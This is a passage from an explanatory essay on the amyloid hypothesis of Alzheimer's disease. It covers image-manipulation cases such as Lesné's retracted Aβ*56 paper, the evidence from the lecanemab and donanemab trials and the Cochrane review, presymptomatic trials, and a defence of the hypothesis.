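Some researchers had early reasons for doubt. Before Lesné moved to Minnesota, he had worked with Denis Vivien, a cell biologist at Caen, on another paper for a *Nature* journal. Vivien told Piller that some of Lesné's images looked dubious and that students had failed to reproduce the results. Lesné denied wrongdoing. Vivien had no proof, but he withdrew the paper and broke off contact. In 2008 Dennis Selkoe reported in two papers that he could not find Aβ∗56 in human tissue or fluid. Alzforum's *Sylvain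 Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reports that many other researchers had been unable to replicate the work, but most had not published their failures.

Ashe's own laboratory also weakened part of the case in 2019, when it published evidence that the bands it had reported as Aβ∗56 in human spinal fluid might have been fragments of APP, the protein from which amyloid-beta comes. According to a second paper that year, the detection method could itself create false bands. Ashe still maintained that her staff regularly found Aβ∗56 in some mice.

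### From PubPeer to retraction

In December 2021 Schrag searched for "Alzheimer's" on PubPeer, a website where scientists point out possible errors in published papers. He found comments about duplicated bands in papers from *The Journal of Neuroscience*, confirmed the duplications with software, and noticed that Lesné was an author of three of the papers. He then checked Lesné's other work, which led him to the 2006 paper. He and Elisabeth Bik, a well-known image analyst, eventually identified more than 20 suspect papers by Lesné, 10 of them about Aβ∗56, with more than 70 questionable images.

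Schrag reported his concerns to NIH in January 2022. *Science* then spent six months checking them. Bik and a second independent analyst, Jana Christopher, supported his main findings but warned that image processing might have accidentally caused some of the oddities. Schrag accepted this. Selkoe, who had more reason than most to defend oligomers, also examined the file. He found at least 12 to 15 images that he could explain only by manipulation, though he did not see it in every image.

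Schrag had pointed to apparent cut marks around some bands in the 2006 paper. Ashe defended the paper by posting less processed versions of the images on PubPeer. The marks were missing from these, so they were probably harmless digital artefacts. But Schrag and Selkoe thought the new versions showed even more clearly that someone had copied bands from one part of a blot to another. The pair that scored 0.98 came from one of the images Ashe posted. Neither band in that pair was meant to be Aβ∗56, though Schrag suspected that other copied bands had made Aβ∗56 look more abundant.

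Lesné and his co-authors corrected two other papers in 2022. Schrag found signs of alteration in the replacement images too.

*Nature* retracted the 2006 paper on 24 June 2024, more than 18 years after publishing it, according to the journal's page for the paper. Nearly 16 of those years passed before Schrag contacted NIH, and investigation and argument took the remaining two years and five months. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites signs of "excessive manipulation, including splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool", and states that the authors could not verify the data from their records. Lesné disagreed with the retraction, six of the other authors agreed, and one did not reply to the journal.

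*Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer’s paper containing doctored images* reports that Ashe had by then accepted that someone had manipulated figures. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer’s researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025) reports that she agreed to the retraction partly because she thought newer research had confirmed the original result about Aβ∗56. Others would have little reason to agree with her until independent laboratories found the oligomer and showed that it harms memory.

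In 2023 the University of Minnesota announced that it had cleared Lesné of misconduct over the *Nature* paper and was still examining other papers, according to News From The States. This is compatible with the journal's decision, because a journal needs to decide only whether the data are reliable. Under the university's current policy, *Research Misconduct* (2025), a finding of misconduct also requires evidence that someone probably acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A university without the original records may be unable to establish who altered an image, or why.

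Lesné's resignation took effect on 1 March 2025. The university gave no reason, but confirmed that it had told journals about "data integrity concerns" in four more of his papers and recommended retraction where appropriate. *Reflecting on yet another year of scientific fraud*, an opinion article in the Minnesota Star Tribune, criticises the inquiry for taking two and a half years and leading to action on only four of 20 flagged papers.

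*Science Signaling* also retracted a 2017 paper on Aβ∗56 in 2025, again over Lesné's objection, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's news round-up *Alzheimer's Paper Retracted; Lipoic Acid and MS; Botched Autism Drug Rollout*. In 2026 *Neurobiology of Aging* withdrew a 2011 paper because one of its figures duplicated a figure in the 2006 paper, as Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues' *Retraction notice* (2026) explains. In Piller's article, Selkoe had already pointed out what appears to be the same duplication, so the journal took more than three and a half years to withdraw the paper after the problem became public.

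### Cassava Sciences and simufilam

Schrag came across Lesné's work while investigating simufilam, an Alzheimer's drug from Cassava Sciences. In August 2021 a lawyer asked him to examine the research behind the drug and paid him $18,000 for the work. The lawyer's clients were two neuroscientists who would profit if Cassava's share price fell. The payment should be disclosed, but it does not affect whether two bands match. Schrag told Piller that he had never bet against the company himself.

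Cassava claimed that simufilam restored the shape of filamin A, a protein the company blamed for Alzheimer's dementia. Schrag sent reports to NIH on 34 papers by scientists linked to Cassava. These scientists included Hoau-Yan Wang of the City University of New York (CUNY), who had collaborated with the company for 15 years. Cassava denied any misconduct.

By July 2022, journals had retracted seven of the papers, five of them in *PLOS ONE*. But editors at *Neuroscience* found no improper manipulation in a 2005 paper by Wang and colleagues. *The Journal of Clinical Investigation* examined high-resolution versions of some of the images in a 2012 paper that Schrag had questioned, could not confirm his findings, and did not investigate further. These two decisions are a reason to be cautious about allegations based only on published images.

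CUNY exonerated Wang, "sort of", according to an October 2025 *Science* headline cited in the online biography *Hoau-Yan Wang*. He had retired by then.

The criminal case against Wang ended without a verdict or a ruling on whether his images were genuine. In June 2024 federal prosecutors charged him with defrauding the government of $16 million in research grants. In October 2025, after jury selection, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case "in the interests of justice". Jaeger's *DOJ dismisses indictment against Cassava advisor amid legal flaws* dates the dismissal to 23 October, while Being Patient's *Cassava Fraud Case Dismissed, Closing a Chapter in Alzheimer’s Drug Saga* gives 17 October. Prosecutors cannot bring the charges again. Dykema, the firm that represented Wang, attributes the dismissal in *Litigator of the Week* (2025) to favourable evidence that its lawyers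 uncovered late in the proceedings.

Cassava announced in November 2024 that simufilam had not slowed decline in its first phase 3 trial, and in March 2025 it reported the same for the second. These failures do not show that the research was fraudulent, since drugs based on honest research fail too. But Schrag had warned in 2021 that volunteers might face side effects with no chance of benefit, and the FDA had refused to pause the trials.

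### Masliah, Tessier-Lavigne and Zlokovic

Eliezer Masliah was the most powerful of the accused scientists. From 2016 to 2024 he directed neuroscience at the National Institute on Aging, where he oversaw research worth nearly $2.6 billion a year. In September 2024 NIH announced a finding of misconduct against him, and he lost the post. Three days before his removal, he had spoken at the opening of NIH's Alzheimer's research summit. Alzforum's *Data Fabrication Ousted NIA Neuroscience Director Eliezer Masliah* describes a dossier of suspect papers published between 1997 and 2023, all of which only Masliah had co-authored. In one apparent example, two different crops of the same picture of a mouse's hippocampus are presented as coming from a normal animal and a genetically altered one.

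By November 2026 journals had retracted 32 of Masliah's papers, 15 of them that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026). He has co-authored more than 800, and journals are still examining them. He spent much of his career studying alpha-synuclein, a protein central to Parkinson's disease.

Marc Tessier-Lavigne, then president of Stanford University, faced a different accusation. In 2009, while leading research at the drug company Genentech, he had co-authored a much-publicised *Nature* paper on the cause of Alzheimer's. Theo Baker, a student journalist, began investigating after learning of complaints on PubPeer. According to National Review, *The Stanford Daily* alleged in February 2023 that an internal review at Genentech had found falsified data in the 2009 paper and that Tessier-Lavigne had kept the finding quiet. He denied the allegations.

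An independent panel reviewed 12 of his papers and cleared him of fraud, but criticised him for not correcting the scientific record. He resigned as president, according to Chemistry World's *Stanford president resigns after independent review finds problems with his research*. Nocera's *Bad Science* (2026) adds that journals retracted papers he had co-authored, and that the panel concluded others had manipulated the data without his knowledge.

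Whistleblowers have also made allegations against Berislav Zlokovic of the University of Southern California. A physician discussing Piller's book on Alzforum in 2025 still called them allegations, and they should not be treated as findings.

### How much of the hypothesis depended on this work?

Piller's book *Doctored* (2025) makes a strong claim. In the extract published by Science Friday, he writes that Schrag uncovered fabricated data "instrumental to keeping the amyloid hypothesis supreme" at the expense of other ideas. Hardy replied that the genetic evidence came from many laboratories and has nothing to do with the disputed images. He also argued that only Lesné's case concerned amyloid. The subjects of the disputed work mostly support him:

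| Scientist | Main subject of the questioned work | Relation to the amyloid hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lesné | Aβ∗56 | Supported the idea that oligomers do the damage |
| Wang | Filamin A and insulin resistance | Proposed a different drug target, though linked to amyloid |
| Masliah | Largely alpha-synuclein | Mainly relevant to Parkinson's disease |
| Tessier-Lavigne | A different fragment of APP | Offered a rival to amyloid-beta |
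| Zlokovic | Stroke and the brain's blood vessels | Largely separate |

The dates also support Hardy. Geneticists made their main discoveries about amyloid in the 1990s, before Lesné had published anything on the subject, and those discoveries would stand without any of these five people's papers.

Popular accounts often tie fraud cases too closely to the amyloid hypothesis. Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026) refers to scientists indicted for fraud "over the issue" of whether amyloid is the central driver. Wang's indictment concerned grants connected with simufilam, a drug whose main target was filamin A, and the court had dismissed the indictment six months before the article appeared.

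The better argument for Piller's view is the 2006 paper's timing. The paper seemed to provide direct evidence that oligomers do more harm than plaques, an auxiliary assumption that defenders of the hypothesis were using to explain awkward results. Thomas Südhof of Stanford told Piller that the paper gave an "important boost" to the amyloid and oligomer hypotheses as doubts were growing. Donna Wilcock, then at the University of Kentucky, said it led many other researchers to look for similar oligomers.

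Piller also reports that annual NIH support for studies labelled "amyloid, oligomer, and Alzheimer's" rose from near zero in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. That figure is weak evidence of one paper's effect, because it covers all research on amyloid oligomers and NIH's entire dementia budget grew rapidly in those years. Charles Glabe of the University of California, Irvine, a co-author of the paper, told Alzforum that plenty of other laboratories were already working on their own oligomers, which differed in size and name. He thought researchers had turned to oligomers because they needed to reconcile the genetics with the poor match between plaques and symptoms, and added that such explanations "are always suspicious". Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen did not think the field would have developed differently without Lesné.

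The effect on drug development was probably small. Samorodnitsky reports in *What now for the amyloid hypothesis?* that none of the 143 drugs in trials in January 2022 targeted Aβ∗56. Lars Lannfelt of Uppsala University, whose laboratory developed the forerunner of lecanemab, told Alzforum that he had pursued soluble clusters because of the Arctic mutation, which his group described in 2001. Ashe, who had long argued that drugs against plaques would probably fail, complained that Piller had blamed her for a strategy she opposed. Companies did test other drugs, such as crenezumab, against oligomers, but they had many reasons besides Lesné's paper to do so.

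Some defenders go too far in the other direction. Jeffrey Cummings told Samorodnitsky that other researchers had proved the Aβ∗56 finding false within about two years. Selkoe's 2008 papers reported only that he could not find Aβ∗56 in people, which was good reason for doubt but did not disprove the results in mice and rats. Hardy wrote that the paper had "no great influence", and pointed out that neither his review with Selkoe nor the other major reviews had cited it, but Selkoe had cited it at least 13 times elsewhere. In *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, Selkoe and Cummings accuse *Science* of overstating the paper's importance, but 2,300 citations are hard to reconcile with the idea that hardly anyone took it seriously.

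Hardy estimates the loss at several laboratories' time and "several millions of dollars", which is probably too low. If NIH's spending on amyloid oligomers grew steadily between 2006 and 2021, it came to about $2 billion. If the paper influenced only 1 per cent of that, it affected $20 million of spending. But even several times that sum would be a small part of what NIH spent on Alzheimer's, and nobody knows how much of it scientists would have spent on oligomers anyway.

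Newer allegations could matter more to the science, though they may not help critics of amyloid. In August 2026 *Science* questioned clinical records and images behind research on two rare gene variants, Christchurch and Reelin-COLBOS, that seemed to protect members of a Colombian family with inherited Alzheimer's. One woman had stayed well for about 30 years longer than expected. Exame's *Investigação científica coloca em dúvida genes ligados à proteção contra o Alzheimer* (2026) reports that outside experts found possible duplicate images and objected to changes in the recorded ages at which some participants in a 2024 study first had symptoms. The researchers stand by their conclusions, and one of them, Yakeel Quiroz, says the changes followed more detailed clinical reviews.

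These cases attracted interest partly because they suggested that a person could have a lot of amyloid without developing dementia. If the allegations are correct, the field will lose some of its best evidence that drugs could block the disease after amyloid has accumulated. This would not affect the evidence that amyloid starts the disease.

### Is Alzheimer's research worse than other fields?

Sleuths concentrate on authors they already suspect, so famous cases cannot be used to estimate how common image manipulation is. That requires checking papers that nobody has picked out in advance. Elisabeth Bik checked 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals by eye for a survey she published with Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang in 2016. They found problematic duplicated images in 3.8 per cent, and judged that at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Two years later they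 and their colleagues reported a rate of 6.1 per cent among 960 papers in *Molecular and Cellular Biology*.

At these rates, one doctored paper near the top of a large field needs no special explanation. Suppose each of a field's 50 most influential papers has a 1.9 per cent chance of containing deliberately manipulated images, which is half of Bik's overall rate. The chance that at least one does is 62 per cent. Influential papers may be less likely than average to contain such images because more people examine them, or more likely because authors have more to gain.

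Some fields may be much worse than Alzheimer's research. The Transmitter's *The retraction files* describes how first-time sleuths found potential problems in hundreds of papers about early brain injury after subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). No single hypothesis or group of famous scientists has dominated public debate there as amyloid has in Alzheimer's. Without a comparable survey of Alzheimer's papers, it is unclear whether such problems are more or less common in that field than in biomedicine on average.

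### Did dominance make fraud easier?

An idea's popularity can probably protect a bad paper. Schrag told Piller that some supporters of the amyloid hypothesis are too uncritical of work that seems to confirm it. Wilcock said that Ashe's reputation added to the paper's impact, and Piller notes that researchers may hesitate to contradict a famous investigator. Powerful friends may also help. In May 2022, four months after Schrag alerted NIH, the agency awarded Lesné a grant for up to five years. Austin Yang, the NIH officer responsible for the grant, had co-authored the 2006 paper. He declined to comment, and there is no evidence that he influenced the award.

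Many of the same failures occurred in research where amyloid had no role. Journals at the time rarely screened images, whatever the topic. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, says closer scrutiny began around 2017. In 2024, *Nature* retracted a prominent stem-cell paper, also from the University of Minnesota, after similar allegations about images. Masliah built much of his career on a different protein, and his suspect papers went back to 1997.

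Tessier-Lavigne's 2009 paper is the most useful comparison because it challenged the standard view of amyloid-beta. Scientists inside and outside Genentech had trouble replicating a key part of it. At least one senior executive thought he should retract it, according to a later company investigation, and by 2012 Genentech had quietly dropped the programme. The public learned of these doubts only in 2023, by which time other researchers had cited the paper 816 times. People who could not reproduce Aβ∗56 mostly kept quiet too. The best-known exception was Selkoe, a leading advocate of the amyloid hypothesis. This suggests that loyalty to amyloid was not the main reason for the silence, since it should have made Selkoe among the last to publish a failure and Genentech among the first.

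Popularity made the fraud more visible. Sleuths have more reason to check a paper with 2,300 citations than one with 20, and short sellers will pay for scrutiny only when a company is worth betting against. Visibility can also be harmful. The physician who wrote on Alzforum said that Piller's reports had made one of his patients reconsider treatment, and that colleagues had told him about participants leaving trials of anti-amyloid drugs.

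The dominance of the amyloid hypothesis probably did more to delay the correction than to get the paper published. Hardy recalls that people discussed Aβ∗56 with deep scepticism in conference corridors soon after the paper appeared, and he describes this as the old way scientists let unreliable papers die. That worked for people who heard those conversations, but a graduate student in another country, or a company scientist choosing a drug target, would have found a paper in *Nature* with thousands of citations and very few published failures to replicate it.

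## Do the drugs approved since 2023 prove the hypothesis right?

The retraction of Lesné's paper did not help settle whether the amyloid hypothesis is true. Two antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, provide much better evidence, because they clear a lot of plaque and patients who receive them decline slightly more slowly. This is good evidence for a modest form of the driver claim, that amyloid-beta contributes to the illness once symptoms have appeared. It does not show that amyloid-beta starts the disease. Doctors also still disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit.

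### The two successful trials

Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, binds soluble clusters of amyloid-beta as well as plaques. The companies tested it in Clarity AD, a phase 3 trial that randomly assigned 1,795 people to infusions of lecanemab or placebo every two weeks for 18 months. All had amyloid and either mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a stage at which memory is worse but daily life is largely unaffected. People on placebo worsened by 1.66 points on the CDR-SB, an 18-point dementia scale, and people on lecanemab by 1.21, according to *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer’s Disease*. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 to 0.67 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

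Donanemab, from Eli Lilly, binds only amyloid-beta that has settled into plaques. Lilly tested it against placebo in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, which enrolled 1,736 people and also lasted about 18 months. Patients on donanemab switched to placebo once their plaque had cleared, which Lilly defined as less than 11 centiloids on one scan or less than 25 on two in a row. The centiloid scale measures plaque, with 0 typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with Alzheimer's dementia.

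Lilly's May 2023 announcement, *Lilly's Donanemab Significantly Slowed Cognitive and Functional Decline in Phase 3 Study*, emphasised that decline was 35 per cent slower. That figure comes from patients with low or medium levels of tau, on a scale that combines cognition and daily activities. John Sims of Lilly and his colleagues published the full results in *JAMA* that July. Across all patients, decline was 22 per cent slower on the same scale and 29 per cent slower on the CDR-SB.

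| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Average CDR-SB at the start | 3.2 | About 4 |
| Worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling, drug v placebo | 13% v 2% | 24% v 2% |
| Small brain bleeds, drug v placebo | 17% v 9% | 31% v 14% |

ARIA includes both swelling and bleeds. The swelling caused symptoms in about 3 per cent of all patients on lecanemab and 6 per cent of those on donanemab. Investigators attributed three deaths in the donanemab group to treatment, and one in the placebo group. *Updated safety results from phase 3 lecanemab study in early Alzheimer’s disease* reports no deaths related to lecanemab during the 18-month trial. Nine people died in the extension that followed, and investigators considered four of those deaths possibly related to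 the drug. Lilly has since found that starting donanemab at a lower dose reduces swelling, and the FDA approved the new schedule in July 2025, according to BioSpace.

Side effects can also bias a trial, because patients and relatives may guess from them who is receiving the drug and report more hopefully. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* notes that 26.4 per cent of people on lecanemab had infusion reactions. But Alzforum reports that donanemab's results changed little when Lilly excluded everyone with ARIA, so guessing is unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

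Both drugs act on amyloid-beta, and each slowed decline in a large randomised trial. This strongly supports the modest driver claim. *A light at the end of the tunnel* adds that lecanemab improved markers of tau pathology and nerve damage, as one would expect if amyloid acts upstream of tau. The same results count against any stronger version of the claim, because lecanemab reduced plaque by 59 centiloids more than placebo did, yet patients still declined at 73 per cent of the placebo rate.

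### How a 27 per cent slowing can be less than half a point

The 27 per cent is the 0.45-point difference divided by the 1.66-point decline on placebo. The half point is measured on a scale that runs to severe dementia, which few of these patients would have reached within 18 months. Even a drug that stopped the decline completely could have prevented a loss of only 1.66 points, or 9 per cent of the scale, and lecanemab prevented a loss of 2.5 per cent.

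The drugs' effect may be easier to interpret as a delay in decline. If decline is steady, people on lecanemab were as impaired after 18 months as people on placebo were after about 13, a delay of roughly five months. For donanemab, Alzforum reports a delay of 7.5 months on the CDR-SB and 4.5 months on the trial's main scale. The gap between those figures is a reason not to treat either as exact.

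Critics say an effect this small makes no practical difference to patients. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Zeng, Tseng and colleagues, 2023), a letter from doctors to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cites an estimate that the smallest clinically relevant change on the CDR-SB is 1 to 2 points. Patients on placebo worsened by only 1.66 points, so lecanemab would have had to slow decline by 60 per cent to make a 1-point difference, and to leave patients better than they were at the start to make a 2-point difference. Two points is therefore an unreasonable test for an 18-month trial in early disease.

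Another problem with applying the threshold is that it describes a change in one person's score, whereas 0.45 is a difference between two averages. A drug that stopped the disease in 27 per cent of patients and did nothing for the rest would have the same average benefit as one that slowed everyone's decline by 27 per cent, but with the first drug about a quarter of patients would gain something they could notice. Eli Lilly reported that 47 per cent of people on donanemab had not declined on the CDR-SB after a year, compared with 29 per cent on placebo. These figures may mean that some people benefit much more than average. They may also exaggerate the effect, because a small shift in scores can move many people across a cut-off if they were already close to it.

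### The Cochrane review

The argument over the size of the drugs' effect intensified in April 2026, when Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis by Francesco Nonino and colleagues. They pooled 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants in total, and concluded that after 18 months the effects on cognition and disease severity were trivial and the effect on daily functioning was "small at best". Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* also reports brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers found no increase in deaths or other serious side effects.

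Trials measure cognition on different scales, so reviewers often convert the results to a standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average change on the drug − average change on placebo) / standard deviation of the changes

The standard deviation measures how much patients vary. An SMD of −1 would mean that the average patient on the drug worsened by one standard deviation less than the average patient on placebo. The review found −0.11 for cognition and −0.12 for severity on the CDR-SB. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of −0.12 means that a randomly chosen patient on the drug has about a 53 per cent chance of declining less than a randomly chosen patient on placebo, compared with 50 per cent if the drug had no effect.

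Most of the critics objected to combining the trials at all. Bart De Strooper said that mixing the antibodies now in use with failed drugs "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026), 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, and three tested aducanumab, which Biogen has withdrawn. Only two tested the antibodies now in use.

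An illustration with invented numbers shows what he means. Suppose that two trials find a benefit of 0.45 points, fifteen find none, and all 17 count equally:

(2 × 0.45 + 15 × 0) / 17 ≈ 0.05 points

The average is about a ninth of the benefit in the two successful trials, and it describes none of the drugs.

The actual review did not dilute the results this much. Only nine trials contributed to the CDR-SB figure, and reviewers do not normally weight trials equally. The confidence interval in Clarity AD implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The pooled effect of −0.12 standard deviations would then be a difference of nearly 0.3 points, and lecanemab's effect alone would be about −0.19 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. De Strooper is right that pooling made the approved drugs look worse, but even without pooling, their effect on this measure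 is small.

Ross Dunne of the University of Manchester raises a further objection, quoted by the British charity Alzheimer's Society (2026). Five of the 17 trials did not require a test for Alzheimer's biomarkers, so they included many people without the disease. We cannot determine whether removing plaque works from a pooled result that includes these trials and others in which the antibody left most of the plaque in place.

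The reviewers nevertheless concluded that successful removal of amyloid did not seem to be associated with meaningful benefit, and that research should focus on other mechanisms. Their senior author, Edo Richard of Radboud University Medical Centre, cited an "absence of correlation between amyloid removal and clinical benefit" in Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*. John O'Brien of the University of Cambridge, however, told Alzheimer's Society that the drugs that lower amyloid fastest and furthest are the ones with clinical benefits. O'Brien's view fits the individual trials better, since lecanemab and donanemab removed far more plaque than bapineuzumab or solanezumab. But aducanumab also removed plaque, yet its two trials conflicted, and comparing a few drugs tested on different patients can't settle the question.

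Robert Howard, professor of old age psychiatry at University College London, told reporters that the benefits were already too small in individual trials, before any pooling, at around 2 per cent of the range of the tests. In his view, they reached statistical significance only because so many people took part, and they fell short of accepted levels of clinical efficacy. The 2 per cent figure is a weak argument, because even a drug that stopped decline completely would have scored only 9 per cent in Clarity AD. His point about trial size is better, because a trial with 1,800 participants can detect a difference that no doctor would notice in the clinic, so a low p-value is no reason to think that a patient will notice it.

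The review is therefore fair evidence against a strong version of the treatment claim (that removing amyloid-beta helps patients), but only for people who already have symptoms. The review did not cover people treated before symptoms began, so its recommendation to move research away from amyloid goes further than its evidence.

### Does the benefit grow?

Half a point would matter much more if the gap between treated and untreated patients kept widening. If lecanemab slows decline by 27 per cent for as long as people take it, each stage of the disease will last about 1.4 times as long (1 ÷ 0.73). But the drug may instead delay the disease once, by five months, in which case continuing the infusions would not add to that gain. The Clarity AD trial's eighteen months were too short to tell which is true. There is no longer a placebo group for comparison, because Eisai and Biogen offered lecanemab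 to everyone who finished the trial and 95 per cent accepted.

In November 2026 the companies announced results for 351 people who had taken the drug for five years. They compared them with untreated people from two observational studies, ADNI and the Swedish study BioFINDER. Eisai and Biogen's *New Five-Year Lecanemab Data from Clarity AD Study Long-Term Extension Presented* (2026) gives these differences on the CDR-SB:

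| Time on lecanemab | Advantage over ADNI | Advantage over BioFINDER |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.00 points | 1.42 points |
| 4 years | 1.78 points | 2.24 points |
| 5 years | 2.05 points | 2.54 points |

If the advantage grew at the rate seen in Clarity AD, it would reach 1.5 points after five years, so these results are better than the trial would lead one to expect. But EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) points out that the randomised comparison ended at 18 months. The 351 people are 39 per cent of the 898 who began on lecanemab, and patients who are getting worse are more likely to stop. People who volunteer for drug trials may also be healthier or better supported than those in observational studies. The choice of comparison group changes the five-year advantage by 0.49 points, more than lecanemab's effect in the randomised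 trial.

The companies also claim that lecanemab reduced the risk of progressing to the next stage of disease by 36 per cent compared with the ADNI group. By five years, 61.9 per cent of treated patients and 77.5 per cent of the ADNI group had progressed, a relative difference of only 20 per cent. The 36 per cent figure presumably reflects how soon people progressed as well as how many.

Lilly has followed donanemab patients for three years and also reports a growing advantage over ADNI. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Extended Phase III Trial of Alzheimer’s Drug Showed Growing Benefit* describes a more useful comparison, between people randomly assigned to receive donanemab from the start and people who switched to it from placebo. If the drug only relieved symptoms, the late starters should have caught up, but the early starters remained less likely to progress to the next stage of the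 disease. This suggests a lasting effect, although the comparison can't measure the total benefit because both groups took the drug.

Plaque returned slowly after patients stopped donanemab, at 2.4 centiloids a year, according to BioSpace. At that rate, someone who stopped at 10 centiloids would take about six years to reach 24, roughly where a scan begins to look positive. A short course could therefore keep plaque low for years, though plaque scans don't measure how patients feel or function.

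Lilly seems to recognise the weakness of outside comparisons. At a conference in July 2026, one of its scientists gave a talk on whether to use external control groups or extrapolate from the trial itself. The company called this "a key methodological question" in *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026). For now, the extensions add some support to the treatment claim, but much less than one would expect from their large numbers.

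### Treating people before symptoms

If accumulating amyloid-beta starts the disease (the initiation claim), removing it early should do far more good than removing it later. The clearest way to test this is in families with inherited Alzheimer's. Mutation carriers in the same family tend to fall ill at similar ages, so researchers can estimate roughly when symptoms should begin and start treatment years earlier. The Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network Trials Unit (DIAN-TU), led by Washington University in St. Louis, runs trials of this kind.

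DIAN-TU gave 144 carriers gantenerumab, solanezumab or placebo, and in 2020 its investigators reported that neither antibody had slowed cognitive decline. They then offered all the carriers gantenerumab at higher doses. In 2025 Randall Bateman and his colleagues reported in *The Lancet Neurology* that 22 carriers who had started without symptoms and had taken the drug longest, for about eight years on average, had a 47 per cent lower risk of clinical decline than comparable untreated carriers.

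This is the most direct human evidence so far that removing amyloid early might delay the disease, but it is weak. The confidence interval runs from a 73 per cent reduction in risk to a 3 per cent increase, and the comparison was not randomised. Among all 53 carriers who started without symptoms and took gantenerumab at any point, the risk was only 21 per cent lower, and that estimate is even less certain. If the larger effect is real, it supports the initiation and treatment claims for inherited Alzheimer's, but we still wouldn't know whether they hold for people who develop the disease in old age.

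Two much larger trials should provide better evidence about the common form. One of them, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, is testing donanemab against placebo in people who have signs of the disease but no symptoms. According to the registry entry *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, Lilly began the trial in August 2021, plans to include 2,996 people and expects to finish collecting the main data in November 2027. The participants are 55 to 80 years old, and about 800 of them are in an added study of a different starting dose, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry. In September 2026, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* described the trial as still exploring whether early detection can delay progression.

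The other trial, AHEAD 3-45, is testing lecanemab in people with normal cognition and intermediate or elevated amyloid. It began in July 2020, and Eisai and Biogen said in November 2026 that it was still running. DIAN-TU is combining lecanemab with a drug against tau. Psychiatric Times' *Updates on Remternetug for Alzheimer Disease* reports that DIAN-TU is also testing remternetug, a newer Lilly antibody that can be injected under the skin.

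These trials are a better test than A4, in which solanezumab neither helped healthy people with plaque nor stopped the plaque from building up. Strong results would support the treatment claim in people without symptoms and make the initiation claim much more credible. If the drugs clear plaque thoroughly and still fail, that would be serious evidence against both claims. But participants already have amyloid when they enrol, and some will have tau pathology too, so defenders could still argue that treatment should have started ten years earlier.

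### Schneider-Joseph's defence

Schneider-Joseph accepts that the current drugs are weak, but thinks the amyloid hypothesis is almost certainly right. He claims that amyloid deposits are necessary for every case of Alzheimer's dementia, and that severe deposits are sufficient in almost everyone who lives long enough, usually another 15 to 20 years. He connects amyloid with tau by citing a study of people with normal cognition, in which every extra 10 centiloids of plaque multiplied the probability of abnormal tau within five years by 2.7.

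On this account, existing drugs slow decline by only about 30 per cent because patients receive them after tau has begun to spread by itself. Some side effects may also harm cognition and cancel part of the benefit. He expects better results from treating people before symptoms appear, using antibodies that enter the brain more easily, such as trontinemab, a modified form of gantenerumab. He also argues that even a 30 per cent slowing proves amyloid has some causal role, since removing a harmless by-product would do nothing.

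He is more willing than most defenders to say what would prove him wrong. In his 2025 essay, he offered to bet that within 12 years a treatment aimed only at amyloid would slow cognitive decline by at least 75 per cent in a blinded, randomised trial, with a p-value below 0.001. He would accept sooner that he was wrong if a safe drug cleared amyloid very well in people without symptoms but made no substantial progress towards that figure. He mentions a trial due to report in 2027 as a possible test, and TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is due to report that year.

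Critics can accept the trial results and still reject most of this argument. A drug that clears amyloid might slow decline by 30 per cent either because amyloid starts the disease but patients are treated too late, or because amyloid is only one of several causes of damage in an old brain. A small benefit in people who are already ill therefore cannot establish that amyloid is necessary for the disease, let alone sufficient. To support those claims, Schneider-Joseph has to rely on the genetics of rare families and on an explanation about timing that no completed trial has confirmed.

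Donanemab's results offer some evidence about timing. If patients were treated too late, the drug should have worked better in those with less tau, and it did. It slowed decline on the CDR-SB by 36 per cent in patients with low or medium tau, compared with 29 per cent in all patients. The difference is in the direction Schneider-Joseph predicts, but 36 per cent is less than half the slowing he expects from early treatment. A slowing of 40 per cent in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 would leave the two explanations nearly as hard to separate as they are now. A slowing of 75 per cent would be very hard to explain unless amyloid is the main cause.

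## Would the neglected ideas have done better?

Even if amyloid turns out to be the main cause of Alzheimer's, the field may have lost years by neglecting other ideas. Daniel Alkon, the former NIH scientist who developed bryostatin, told Begley in 2019 that without amyloid's dominance the field would be "10 or 15 years" ahead. He can be right only if one of the neglected ideas leads to a useful treatment and more money would have produced it sooner. Several have now reached proper trials. A drug that lowers tau has shown a hint of benefit, and the others have failed.

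### An antiviral against herpes

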